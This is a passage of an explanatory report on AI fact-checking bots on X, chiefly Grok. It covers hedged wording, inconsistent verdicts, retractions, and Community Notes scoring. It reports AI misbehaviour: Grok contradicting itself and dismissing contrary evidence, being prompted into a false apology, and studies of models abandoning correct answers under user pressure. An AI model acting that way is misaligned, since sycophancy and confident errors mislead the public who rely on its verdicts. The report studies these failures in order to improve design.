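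These gains came under conditions that favoured hedging. The search engine was wrong half the time, so almost anything that made people more sceptical would have helped. The researchers also assigned the hedges at random, regardless of whether an answer was right. With a system that is right nine times in ten, random hedges could make people less accurate. Even with first-person hedges, participants did no better than those who had no AI answers.

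Hedges would be more useful if they appeared mainly on wrong answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well a model's explanations convey its uncertainty to readers. They asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a model's answer was right, using only its written explanation, and compared these estimates with the model's internal probabilities.

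Their measure is how often a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. The models' internal probabilities scored 75% to 78%, while readers' confidence scored only 59% to 60%. The internal probabilities contained useful information about when the models were likely to be wrong, but the models' normal way of writing didn't convey most of it.

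Longer explanations made readers more confident without making them better at spotting wrong answers. Wording that matched the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" when it was low, narrowed the gap. The researchers estimated this by selecting cases in which the wording happened to match, so no reader used a matched system. The matching also didn't improve readers' own answers, perhaps because people who doubt an answer to a hard question may still not know the right one.

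### Does admitting doubt cost trust?

Hedging probably makes some people less willing to use a chatbot. In the medical experiment, Kim and colleagues found that first-person hedges barely changed how trustworthy people thought the system was, with ratings of 3.86 out of 5 compared with 3.90. But people's wish to use it fell from 3.25 to 2.91, and one participant complained that its answers were "very non-committal". Impersonal hedges didn't have this effect, but they also helped people less.

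Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, found a broader penalty for showing uncertainty. They showed 4,927 Americans AI-written search answers on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. Some participants saw colours marking the parts the model was unsure of, and this made them trust the answer less and less willing to share it. Marking the confident parts as well reduced the penalty but didn't remove it. This is bad for a chatbot company, but people reading a thread about an hour-old rumour might do well to be slower to share the bot's reply.

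The loss of trust may not last. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues, some of them at Meta, report a larger experiment with 5,151 American AI users. Each participant saw one chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine, with or without a sign of how reliable it was. The signs had small effects on trust at first, but these disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right.

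In interviews for the same project, people found a confident answer that turned out to be wrong much worse than a low-confidence answer that turned out to be right, which they considered confusing but acceptable. "I'll be very mad," said one, who would probably stop using AI. These were reactions to imagined situations, but something similar happened in the *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* study, where one participant stopped using the AI checker for the rest of the session after its first wrong verdict. Readers of a thread about breaking news often learn the answer within a day, so some are likely to find out if a bot's confident answer was wrong.

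### Comparing the forms a reply can take

A chatbot can open its reply with a verdict such as "false" or "half-true". Professional fact-checkers interviewed for *Show Me the Work* (2025) valued these labels because readers understand them instantly. But most misinformation is neither wholly true nor wholly false, and a full sentence can specify which part is wrong. One fact-checker in Poland preferred readers to remember a sentence such as "this claim is against most recent reports". On X, the opening verdict is also the part of a reply most likely to be included in a screenshot. A one-word verdict is therefore useful when it fits the post's main claim, but dangerous when it fits only the accompanying video.

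Most of the people Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed preferred percentages to "high" or "low" because numbers seemed more exact. But they disagreed about what the number measured. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, some as the share of the answer that was accurate, and others as the share that came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings during a single interview.

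In another experiment, *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to judge an AI fact-checker's verdicts, one of which was "False", with 31% certainty. The researchers had calculated the certainty from how evenly the model's probability was spread between the only two possible verdicts, true and false, so it wasn't the chance that the verdict was right. A reader might misread it that way and conclude that the claim was 69% likely to be true.

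The number may also be a poor guide to accuracy. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) finds that a model's stated confidence reflects how committed it is to an answer more than whether the answer is right. A percentage can help the software choose a verdict, but a public reply would need several more words to explain it.

People understand the order of phrases such as "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am not sure". In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, each step down the scale clearly lowered readers' confidence. People differ a good deal over how likely "very confident" or "likely" is, so a scale of three or four widely spaced phrases is safer than a longer one. The operator would also have to check that each phrase matches how often the chatbot's answers are right.

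**A list of what is known and unknown** answers the reader's next question and separates the parts of a post, but the evidence for its effect on belief is less encouraging. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) ran experiments within days of the shootings of Donald Trump in 2024 and Charlie Kirk in 2025. People who suspected a conspiracy discussed it with an AI that tried to change their minds, read a list of the known facts, or talked to the AI about an unrelated subject.

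Compared with the unrelated conversation, the discussion lowered belief by about 7 points out of 100 in both experiments. It lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than the list did, which implies that the list alone lowered it by only about one point. The AI could respond to each person's own theory, while the list was the same for everyone. A reply bot falls between the two, since it can address the particular post but usually gets only one turn. The result suggests that listing facts relevant to the post, such as the age of its video, would work better than summarising the event.

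None of these experiments tested time stamps, but there is a practical case for putting the time and date of the search in the reply's text. This takes only a few characters and shows late readers how old the search is. X displays when a reply was posted, but a screenshot may leave that out. A chatbot should promise to recheck only if its software will actually run the search again and post the result. Otherwise, the promise gives readers a false reason to think an old reply is still current.

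Chatbot companies already warn users that their products make mistakes. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) notes that people often accept wrong answers anyway, though it also cites a study in which a disclaimer reduced over-trust. The same warning under every reply can't help a reader tell a well-supported verdict from a guess. If a warning appears only on the bot's profile page, most people in the thread will never see it.

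Adding detail about uncertainty can backfire. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang gave 192 people AI answers to medical questions and showed the model's uncertainty in different ways. When the display highlighted individual words, participants agreed with the AI more. When it scored each step of the reasoning, they checked less themselves. Neither display reliably made participants' answers more accurate.

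Chatbots should take similar care with links. Li and Aral found that links raised trust even when they were broken or invented. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) found in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* that random citations also raised trust, but that people who checked the citations trusted the answers less.

It helps to put the evidence where people can see it. In the fact-checking experiment with 208 people, the evidence was one click away on the same screen, and 64% of participants opened every document for every claim. In earlier studies that used outside links, 10% to 28% of people clicked. A reply on X can't hold a document, but it can state the decisive fact and link to the page that supports it.

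### Two replies about the bridge

Suppose the invented Eastgate Bridge post from the previous section went up at 8 am on 5 May 2026 and that a bot gave this answer an hour later:

> False. Eastgate Bridge has not collapsed. No credible outlet reports any incident, the video is old, and the mayor's quote is fabricated.

The reply is right about the video and wrong about the quotation, which is genuine but referred to the city's budget. Its biggest fault is to treat an hour without news as proof that the bridge is standing. On the figures in the previous section, the collapse was still 42% likely at that point. A better reply at 9 am would be:

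> I can't tell yet if Eastgate Bridge has fallen. As of 9 am on 5 May, I had found no word from police, the city or local news. The video was already online in 2024, and the mayor's "It will hold" was about the budget. If you're driving there, you can check the city's road alerts.

The opening clause gives the verdict "unverified" in ordinary words, and in the first person because that form worked better in the medical experiment. It also names the bridge, so a screenshot of that clause alone would still show that the question is open. The rest of the sentence explains that the bot is unsure because it searched and found nothing. It also lists where the bot looked, so a reader who knows of another source can try it.

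The sentences about the video and the mayor carry no hedge because the bot has good evidence for both, and doubt about the bridge is no reason to hedge them. The last line is for the reader who would lose most from a wrong guess. Listing everything still unknown, such as casualties or the cause, would make the reply longer and might suggest there had been an accident.

By 8 pm the bot has still found no report of a collapse. The same empty search now supports a different answer:

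> This is very probably false. A bridge collapse would be local news within hours, and as of 8 pm on 5 May, 12 hours after this post, I have found no report of one at Eastgate. The video was already online in 2024, and the mayor's "It will hold" was about the budget.

This reply opens with a verdict because one now fits the main claim. "Very probably" comes before "false", so cropping the end can't remove it. The reply explains why the silence counts as evidence, so readers who know that the bridge is remote or that the local newsroom has closed can disagree. It leaves out the estimated 5% chance of a collapse because that figure depends on rough assumptions and would look more exact than it is.

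Both replies fit within 280 characters, X's traditional limit, with room for a shortened link to the 2024 copy of the video. That link is the most useful one because anyone can use it to compare the two clips.

### Will people ignore hedges or exploit them?

Many people ignore hedges. In the 208-person experiment, participants used the AI fact-checker's verdict 62.6% of the time when it gave a certainty above 50%, and still used it 46.5% of the time when the certainty was below 50%. Adding a written explanation of the uncertainty didn't change how often they relied on the system. Hedging clearly has some effect, but not enough to make a bad verdict safe to publish.

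Exploitation is harder to measure. A person spreading the bridge rumour could post the 9 am reply with the comment "Even Grok can't deny it," and the headline experiment suggests some readers would be persuaded. Someone who wants to dismiss a real disaster can also quote "I found no word from police" as if it were a denial.

A confident reply can be abused in the same way, and it does more damage when it is wrong. If the bridge really had fallen, a screenshot of "False. Eastgate Bridge has not collapsed" would have been far more useful to a denier than the hedged version. In the headline experiment, the wrong "false" verdicts moved belief more than the "unsure" ones, although with so few headlines the difference could be chance. Confidence doesn't protect readers either. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues found with 80 participants that AI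 explanations help people check claims except when the explanations are convincingly wrong.

A reply can also make a hedge harder to exploit by attacking the rumour's evidence. Someone who posts "Even Grok can't deny it" must then either crop out the sentence about the old video or leave it where everyone can read it. The conspiracy experiments offer some support for pointing out the limits of the evidence. Little was known about the gunman so soon after the attempt on Trump's life, and the AI relied less on facts and more on arguments for caution than it did when discussing older conspiracy theories. Belief still fell by about as much as in the Kirk experiment, where more was known. However, the researchers didn't test the cautious arguments separately, and the conversations were private and lasted several turns.

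A more serious risk is that operators will make their bots hedge every answer to avoid blame, and readers will learn to ignore the hedges. Better models reduce this risk only if they also get better at recognising their own mistakes. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) estimates that a model with an error rate of 25% might have to withhold more than half of its correct answers to bring the rate down to 5%. A bot that can't reliably recognise its mistakes has to hedge many right answers to catch the wrong ones.

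Microsoft recommends first-person hedges in its design guidance, but warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and advises developers to test them with their own users. The developer of a reply bot would do this by randomly varying the wording and counting how often people share, crop or misquote each version. Outsiders can't run that test on Grok. Li and Aral point out that only search companies can test their designs on real users, and they expect the companies to keep the results private. X has even less reason to publish its results, since the wording that serves readers best may also lead them to use the bot less.

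## Keeping answers consistent and correcting wrong ones

A carefully worded reply is of little use if the next person to ask gets the opposite verdict. This happens under breaking news posts because the bot usually writes a new answer for each request, even when hundreds of people ask about the same post.

### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of one) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose the model gives "No" a 65% chance of opening a reply about a video and "Yes" a 35% chance. About one in three people who ask about the video will then get a reply that begins with "Yes". The model continues from that word, so the rest of the reply will usually support it.

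Developers can make the software always choose the most probable token, but answers may still vary. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines traces this mainly to how busy the servers are. They process many users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which the chips add numbers. The order can change the result because computers round as they go. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, the 0.1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0, but if it subtracts first, the result is 0.1. Tiny differences like this can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally probable.

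*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these variations hardly matter when a token's probability is close to 0 or 1, but have a considerable effect when it is between 0.2 and 0.8. They therefore affect answers most when a model is undecided, as it often should be an hour after an explosion. Models are fairly consistent on better-documented subjects. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) ran 270 prompts about computer security and privacy ten times each on five models. The share of prompts that got consistent answers ranged from 89.6% for Qwen 3 to 97.4% for Llama 4.

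The wording of a question also matters, especially when the question takes a falsehood for granted. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested one small model, Minerva-7B, on 25 false statements. When a question assumed the falsehood while asking about something else, such as the population of "London, capital of France", the model went along with about 18 of the 25, judging from the paired comparisons. When the prompt stated the falsehood openly and then asked for the truth, the model went along with at most three. "When did Iran hit this airport?" may therefore be a riskier question than "Did Iran hit this airport?"

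Factnameh's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it for Iran War* describes a similar pattern in an audit of five models. Some adopted a question's wording and causal logic, and others did not.

The bot can also receive different material when two people ask the same question in the same words. A search may return new pages ten minutes later, and each branch of a thread contains different posts. Outsiders usually can't tell which of these caused a particular contradiction, because only the operator has the search records and the model's probabilities.

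Wack and Warren's data from early 2026 give a rough idea of how often Grok contradicts itself. Of the 19,042 posts it judged true or false, 233 (1.2%) received both verdicts. But the sample included only one request in ten, so most posts appeared with a single answer and couldn't show a conflict. With 23,572 answers in total, at most 4,530 posts had more than one, and at least 5% of those received conflicting verdicts, although a language model sorted the verdicts and may have misread a few.

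### One video, 312 answers

The most detailed record of such contradictions comes from DFRLab's study of the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. An AI-made video of a ruined airport, supposedly Tel Aviv's Ben Gurion, drew more than 6.8 million views on X. The man who uploaded it insisted it was real and challenged people to check with Grok. He tagged Grok himself, and it called the video "likely fabricated". Other users kept asking, tagging Grok 353 times, and it answered 312 times.

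Chatbot answers about a video that appeared to show a damaged airport switched between confirming and denying the damage, sometimes within the same minute. MPR News' *As Iran and Israel fought, people turned to AI for facts* quotes one answer that the video "likely shows real damage" and another that it was "likely not authentic". Other answers placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, although the only text in the video was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

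Before a Community Note appeared under the post, 31% of Grok's answers confirmed damage at Tel Aviv airport, or 34% counting those that placed the damage at another airport. The earliest screenshot of the note is from 2.39 pm Eastern time, and Grok began citing it at 2.40. Grok used the note 67 times to reject the video, and its accuracy improved, but a few later replies still described the footage as real.

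Grok also contradicted itself about who was posting. It described an account called Daily Iran Military as "the official account of Iran's military" in one reply and "not the official Iranian military account" in another. Scarce evidence can't explain this, because the profile carried the label "Commentary account". Grok told one user that a different account was "not an official Iranian government account" and another that it was "tied to Iran's government". Both statements could be true, but readers who each saw only one would get very different ideas of the source. Both accounts had the blue tick that X gives to paying subscribers. The tick once meant that the platform had verified the account holder's identity.

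Grok was much more consistent about a rumour that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and was safe in Israel. The person who posted it had made the same claim earlier as an April Fool's joke, but the new post drew over four million views. DFRLab examined more than 170 of Grok's replies and found that Grok declined to confirm the story in every one. There was no picture to misread, and probably little real news that resembled the claim, so most searches would have found no support for it. The airport video, by contrast, circulated among genuine reports of missile strikes, including an earlier attack on the same airport.

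Steady answers aren't necessarily right. A bot that had called the airport video real 312 times would have been perfectly consistent.

### What happens when many people ask

Suppose each answer about the airport had a 31% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. If five people asked, the chance that at least one would get a wrong answer is 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%. With ten people, it is 98%. Someone who wanted a wrong answer could keep asking, and would need about three attempts on average (1 ÷ 0.31). One wrong answer is enough for someone to share a screenshot, and people who see the screenshot don't see the answers that contradict it.

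Real answers aren't fully independent, because requests made close together retrieve much the same pages. Suppose the error rate was 10% in half the hours and 52% in the other half, which still averages 31%. If five people asked within the same hour, there would be a 69% chance that at least one of them got a wrong answer. If all five got an identical answer, the chance would stay at 31%.

A much more accurate bot would still have this problem on popular posts. If it got only 1% of answers wrong, it would have a 96% chance of making at least one mistake in 312 independent answers.

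### When Grok would not back down

After Israeli strikes in north-west Tehran in March 2026, a genuine video showed fire burning in the drainage canals along a boulevard. According to RTÉ, Grok told users that the video showed the 2017 Skirball Fire, which burned beside a Los Angeles freeway. Users attached notes to Grok's reply, and some posted footage of the 2017 fire for comparison. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, told the bot to "revise your understanding based on the Community Note".

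Grok replied that it had checked the sources again and that the clip "still matches the 2017 Skirball Fire". It acknowledged that strikes on Tehran's oil depots had taken place, but dismissed the Persian road signs in the video as edits. Those signs were strong evidence that the video was not filmed in California, and once Grok had treated them as forgeries, hardly anything visible in the video could have changed its answer. The thread may have made the problem worse, because the model's input includes its own earlier replies along with everyone else's.

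Grok's mistake was to keep its answer when it had evidence against it. Refusing an executive's order was reasonable, because a bot that changed its verdicts on the platform's instructions would be harder to trust.

Changing an answer doesn't always correct it. Grok first identified another war video as fireworks in Valencia. When users objected, it said the video showed a building collapse in Tyre, in southern Lebanon, and claimed that CNN and Euronews had verified this. The video actually showed an Israeli strike on Beirut in November 2024, according to Particle.news' *X's Grok Mislabels War Video as Valencia Fireworks Before Backtracking*, which summarises checks by Spanish news organisations.

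A chatbot may repeat an error even after correcting it. When users challenged Grok over the photograph of nine-year-old Mariam Dawwas in Gaza, it answered, "I do not spread fake news; I base my answers on verified sources." It gave the same wrong answer the next day. An exchange in one thread doesn't retrain the model, so a later request starts without the correction unless the software retrieves it.

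Grok has also retracted claims too easily. The Quint's *Can We Depend on Grok or Perplexity to 'Fact-Check' Posts on X?* describes an Indian influencer whom Grok had listed in spring 2025 among the top spreaders of fake news. He then shared a detailed "apology" in which Grok withdrew the accusation for lack of evidence. A Community Note explained that somebody had prompted the bot to write an apology letter. Grok told other users that the apology was misleading, and the influencer replied with a link to a post in which Grok had apologised.

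### Yielding to pressure or to evidence

Many models will abandon a correct answer if a user simply insists. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models changed 4% to 11% of their answers when asked "Are you sure?" and 15% to 34% when the user asserted something false.

Models give in more often as arguments get longer. In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user argued for a false belief for up to 25 turns. After five turns, GPT-5.6 Terra had failed to hold the correct position in 25% of conversations and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 51%. After 25 turns, the figures were 65% and 97%. These figures include a few cases in which the model was wrong from the start. Where researchers could read a model's reasoning, it often still contained the correct position when the model gave in, so the model had evidently yielded to pressure without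 being persuaded. Several people objecting at once in a thread can produce the same pressure quickly.

xAI's models may be firmer than most. Parikh (2026), in *Conduct Under Pressure*, tested 60 models with scripted conversations in which a user kept pushing. In the second set of scenes, xAI's models gave way in 12% of conversations, compared with 38% for OpenAI's and 44% for Google's. The scenes concerned things like a forged reference letter and a plan to leave nursing school, so they are weak evidence about how Grok handles disputed war footage.

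A chatbot that holds firm when users object may also keep answers that are wrong. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) measured how objections affect both right and wrong answers in small open models. After each multiple-choice answer, the test user objected and asked whether the model was sure, without giving a reason. One model, Qwen3-4B, corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones. If a is the share of answers that were right at first, c the share of wrong answers corrected and k the share of right answers abandoned, the objection changes accuracy by (1 − a) × c − a × k.

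The table applies this formula to three bots, with starting accuracies of 69% and 90%. It assumes that a challenged answer is either true or false and that Qwen3-4B's rates stay the same at both accuracies.

| How the bot responds to a challenge | Accuracy if it starts at 69% | Accuracy if it starts at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Never changes its answer | 69% | 90% |
| Reconsiders at Qwen3-4B's rates | 73% | 82% |
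| Always reverses its answer | 31% | 10% |

At those rates, reconsidering improves accuracy only if the bot starts below 76%, because a more accurate bot has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers that it could change to wrong ones.

How much a model can reason before answering also matters. When Lee limited Qwen3-4B's replies to 96 tokens, it corrected only 12.3% of its wrong answers, and its accuracy fell slightly after the objection. Public replies are short, so a reply bot should reason through a challenge at length before it posts. Making the model less likely to change its answers is a poor substitute. In another test, Lee adjusted the model's internal signals until it never changed a right answer, but the share of wrong answers it corrected also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%.

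A bot can avoid much of this trade-off if it responds to new evidence but not to mere insistence. The developer could start a fresh run of the model, giving it the claim and any new link or footage but leaving out its earlier reply and the users' complaints. In the thread under the canal video, that run could have compared the Persian signs, the note and the 2017 footage without being influenced by the earlier answer.

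The software would still have to check how good the new evidence was. In October 2025, Grok told users for much of a week that MSNBC's aerial footage of a protest dated from 2017, when the footage was in fact new. The Community Note that Grok cited was a proposal that raters had not approved, according to That's Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on "fact Checking AI"*. Senator Ted Cruz was among those who accused the network of lying.

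### One answer per post, checked again

The simplest way to prevent contradictions is to prepare one answer for each post and give it to everyone who asks. This would also use less computing power. But then either everyone who asks about a post gets a wrong answer or no one does. If separate answers are wrong 31% of the time, about 31 of every 100 people who ask get a wrong one. With a shared answer, the average number of people who get a wrong answer is the same, but there is a 31% chance that all 100 do.

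A shared answer therefore has to be more reliable than a single draft. The software could write five drafts and use the majority verdict. If each draft had an independent 31% chance of error, the majority would be wrong 18% of the time. The gain would be smaller in practice, because all five would probably draw on the same search results. If a third of the drafts contradict the rest, the evidence is probably too weak for a verdict of true or false.

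The first person to ask should not determine the answer for everyone else. Someone who posts a fake could immediately tag the bot with a loaded question, so the bot would need to write its own neutral version of the claim. It would also need to recognise copies of a video without automatically applying the verdict on one caption to another.

A shared answer can go out of date for everyone at once, so the bot has to recheck it, and the timing of Community Notes suggests when. Among the 968 posts in Wack and Warren's sample that had a displayed note, only 5.7% had one before the first request to Grok. The median note appeared 7.3 hours after that request, and 82.7% had appeared within a day. Checks after one hour, eight hours, a day and a week would pick up nearly all of the notes, but rechecking whenever a note appears would be faster.

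Four extra checks on each of the roughly 8,000 requests a day in early 2026 would add about 32,000 checks a day, about a tenth of the number of replies Grok was posting daily in the autumn of 2025. The actual number could be higher, since the 8,000 includes only requests with a few stock phrases, but shared answers would reduce it.

In the same sample, 98 displayed notes disputed the central claim of a post that Grok had judged true. Some of those notes may have been wrong, but each was a reason to recheck Grok's verdict.

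Rechecking won't fix every error. In Full Fact's trial, Grok still said an AI-made video of a cost-of-living protest was real after the charity had published its check. A recheck can also replace a right answer with a wrong one because chatbots generate text with some randomness. A chatbot should change a published verdict only when it has found new evidence.

### Retractions that readers can see

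Grok's reply placing the Glasgow fire in Tel Aviv has disappeared from X, and it isn't clear who deleted it. Deleting a mistake stops new readers from finding it but doesn't correct the people who already believe it. Screenshots also keep circulating, and anyone who looks for the original finds neither the reply nor a correction.

Grok's explanations to individual users haven't been much better. Chandra found that when people accused it of lying about the Minab school video, Grok replied that it was "just updating on verification". It told someone else that there had been initial confusion with footage from Kabul. Anyone who had received the Peshawar or Kabul answer would have seen these explanations only by chance.

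Whatever the law requires, a useful retraction would appear in the same place as the error. For the Glasgow fire, it might read:

> Corrected 9 March 2026: This fire is near Glasgow Central Station, not in Tel Aviv. My reply of 8 March was wrong.

The correction gives the right location first and admits the mistake, so readers can see what changed without comparing two versions. It could link to Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026), published that day. Grok had also called a genuine photograph of the fire AI-made, and that error would need a separate correction.

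The old text of a corrected answer should stay available behind a link so that replies quoting it still make sense. But if it falsely accuses a named person, the operator should remove the accusation and leave a notice that doesn't repeat the name.

Visible corrections give critics a permanent list of the bot's mistakes, which may be one reason an operator would prefer to delete wrong answers. People can also imitate them, as the apology letters in India showed. X would need a correction label that only its own checking process could add, so that nobody could obtain one by asking the bot to apologise.

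The operator should also notify the people who asked. Bobek and colleagues found that most users seem to ask only once and that few other people see the replies, so someone who received a wrong answer is unlikely to come across a later correction. A direct message would reach much of the original audience, and the operator could also notify users who had liked or reposted the reply. Some people who saw only a screenshot would still miss the correction.

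To send notifications, the operator has to keep a record of who doubted which claims, and that record could be dangerous for someone asking about a war from inside a repressive country. The operator should delete it once the scheduled checks are over. People would mute the notifications if they got too many, so the bot should send one only when its verdict changes. A change from "unverified" to "false" would count, because the person who asked may still be waiting for an answer.

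## How crowd notes handle the same posts

According to X, readers see a Community Note only after enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it helpful. That usually takes hours, and on most questioned posts it never happens.

### How X scores a note

X originally used something close to a majority vote, in which a note qualified if at least 84% of its ratings were positive (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026, *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*). Contributors tended to approve notes by people on their own side and reject the rest, so a lopsided group of raters could get a partisan note displayed. On 28 February 2022 X switched to bridging, a scoring method that favours notes rated helpful by people who usually disagree.

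The bridging software tries to predict how each contributor will rate each note:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

An actual rating counts as 1 for "Helpful", 0.5 for "Somewhat Helpful" and 0 for "Not Helpful". The first term, μ, is a baseline common to all ratings, which was 0.17 on X's full data according to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025). The second, iᵤ, is the rater's leniency. A rater who approves nearly every note has a high iᵤ, so their approval reveals little about any one note. The third, iₙ, is the note's general helpfulness.

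The last part gives each rater a position, fᵤ, and each note a position, fₙ, on a single axis. The product of the two positions is positive when they are on the same side of zero, which raises the predicted rating, and negative when they are on opposite sides, which lowers it.

The software calculates the values that best reproduce all the ratings at once, without using labels for who is conservative or progressive. Two contributors who keep rating the same notes in opposite ways end up far apart on the resulting axis. Bertani and colleagues caution that the axis may also capture disagreements other than party politics.

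Only iₙ counts towards whether a note is displayed. A note that scores 0.40 or more gets the status "Helpful", one that scores −0.08 or less gets "Not Helpful", and anything in between stays at "Needs More Ratings". *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) explains that a high iₙ indicates that raters with different outlooks found the note helpful, because the positions already account for approval from the note's own side.

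Suppose contributors propose two notes under the same post. All the raters sit at either +1 or −1 on the axis, and their leniency is zero. These ratings are invented:

| | Rated helpful at +1 | Rated helpful at −1 | Helpful overall | General helpfulness (iₙ) | Position (fₙ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 171 of 180 | 2 of 20 | 86.5% | 0.355 | 0.425 |
| Neutral note | 15 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 70% | 0.53 | 0.05 |

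The partisan note has an average rating of 0.95 in one camp and 0.10 in the other. The midpoint is 0.525, and subtracting the starting level of 0.17 leaves a general helpfulness of 0.355, which is too low to qualify. The note's position is half the gap between the camps, or 0.425. Adding this to the midpoint gives the first camp's average, and subtracting it gives the second's. The neutral note has far fewer supporters but scores 0.53 and qualifies. The old majority rule would have displayed the partisan note and held back the neutral one.

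The real software also penalises large values, and it penalises general helpfulness five times as heavily as position, so it attributes approval to a shared position whenever it can. If it applied the penalty at every rating in this example, with the raters' own values fixed, the partisan note's score would fall to about 0.27, further below the threshold, while the neutral note's would fall to about 0.46 and still pass.

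The software also applies several filters in addition to the formula. It leaves out notes with fewer than five ratings and raters who have made fewer than ten. It also drops contributors unless at least two thirds of their ratings match the notes' final statuses. This removes careless raters, but it can also remove someone who was right when the crowd was wrong. According to documentation that X updated in March 2025, every qualifying note then waits at least 30 minutes to collect more ratings. The wait can last up to three hours if a second model predicts that the note will lose its status.

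X publishes the scoring code and ratings for its crowd notes, so outsiders can check the results. *Request a Note* (2025), a study of the feature that lets users ask for a note, reran the scoring and got the same status as X for 99.7% of notes. Nobody outside the company can rerun a Grok reply this way.

### What happened to 29,294 doubted posts

Wack and Warren compared the two systems on the same posts. Their 47,899 requests from January and February 2026 concerned 39,186 posts, of which 34,691 were still online that August. They then excluded replies, because contributors rarely write notes on them. They matched the remaining 29,294 posts with X's Community Notes data released on 1 October, so every post had at least seven months to receive a note.

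Grok gave a true or false verdict on 19,042 of these posts and judged 51.4% of them true. These figures exclude posts on which it gave a mixed verdict or declined to judge. If Grok was broadly right, the posts people doubt enough to ask about are about as likely to be true as false. The public seems to expect this. When Wack and Warren asked 1,000 American adults how often Grok answers "true", the median guess was between 45% and 54%.

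Grok's verdicts are an imperfect measure of the truth, and readers often can't check them because most of its answers don't name a source. Wack and Warren gave a Perplexity model 200 posts that Grok had rated true and 200 that it had rated false. Among the claims the model could settle, its verdicts matched 84.2% of Grok's true verdicts and 79.8% of its false ones. The disagreements largely cancelled out, so the split between true and false posts was still nearly equal when Wack and Warren used Perplexity's verdicts instead. Two models can make the same mistakes, though. The missing posts may also make the true share look too high, because people probably delete hoaxes more often than accurate posts.

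Community Notes covered few of the same posts:

| | Judged true by Grok | Judged false by Grok | All questioned posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts with any note written | 10.4% | 25.7% | 15.6% |
| Posts with a displayed note | 1.6% | 7.0% | 3.3% |
| Share of likes on posts with a displayed note | 2.1% | 11.1% | 5.3% |

Contributors evidently concentrate on posts that look false and posts that many people see. In the most-liked fifth of the sample, 6.2% of posts had a displayed note, compared with 0.1% in the least-liked fifth. But more than nine in ten of the most popular doubted posts had no note. Across the sample, Grok's answers outnumbered posts with a displayed note by about thirty to one.

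Because of the bridging rule, most political posts that receive a note have none displayed. Contributors wrote notes on 20.2% of questioned posts about politics and government, but only 2.7% had one displayed, or about 13% of those with a note. For technology posts the figures were 15.2% and 5.1%, so about a third of those with a note had one displayed. For posts about war, the share was 19%. Raters are more likely to split along their usual lines over politics, and Bertani and colleagues cite evidence that polarising posts are less likely to get a note that both sides accept.

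The overlap between posts where people tagged Grok and posts with crowd notes was also small in Grok's first months on X. Bobek and colleagues found notes of any kind on 4.9% of 69,157 posts under which people had tagged Grok for any reason in spring 2025. Among posts that people had asked Grok to verify, 10% had a note and 2.2% had one that raters found helpful enough to display.

### Why a note can't confirm a post

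A contributor who finds that a doubted post is accurate can write a note classifying it as "not misleading". In Wack and Warren's sample, contributors wrote 2,981 such notes on 1,557 posts, and these made up 27.3% of all notes in the sample. X displayed none of them. According to its documentation, X publicly displays only notes that call a post potentially misleading, and shows confirming notes only to other raters. Wack and Warren also found this rule in the scoring code from August 2026, where a filter removes confirming notes before the software can give any note "Helpful" status.

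Raters marked confirming notes helpful 60.6% of the time, compared with 50.0% for notes that flagged a post as misleading. Those are plain percentages rather than bridging scores, so they don't show how many confirming notes would have passed.

In March 2022, X stopped giving confirming notes any status after observing that raters often considered them unnecessary. But in that year's data, raters gave this reason in 11.2% of "Not Helpful" ratings for confirming notes, compared with 49.4% for flagging notes. X has since resumed scoring confirming notes and says it plans to let them become "Helpful".

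The rule makes it harder to use notes to confirm that disputed war footage is genuine. Investigators who had located the school in Minab could have written a note under the video confirming where it was filmed, but X wouldn't have shown it to ordinary readers. They could only hope to get a note shown under a post that denied the footage, or under one of Grok's wrong replies, as other users did with the burning canals in Tehran.

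It is reasonable to be cautious about confirming posts. An accurate post can still mislead, for example by leaving out what happened just before a clip begins, and readers might take a confirming note as an endorsement of the whole post. A confirmation in the first hours of a crisis may also turn out to be wrong. But flagging only false posts can mislead readers too. Wack and Warren cite experiments in which labels on some false headlines made the unlabelled ones seem more accurate. On X, a missing note hardly ever means that volunteers have checked a post and found it true.

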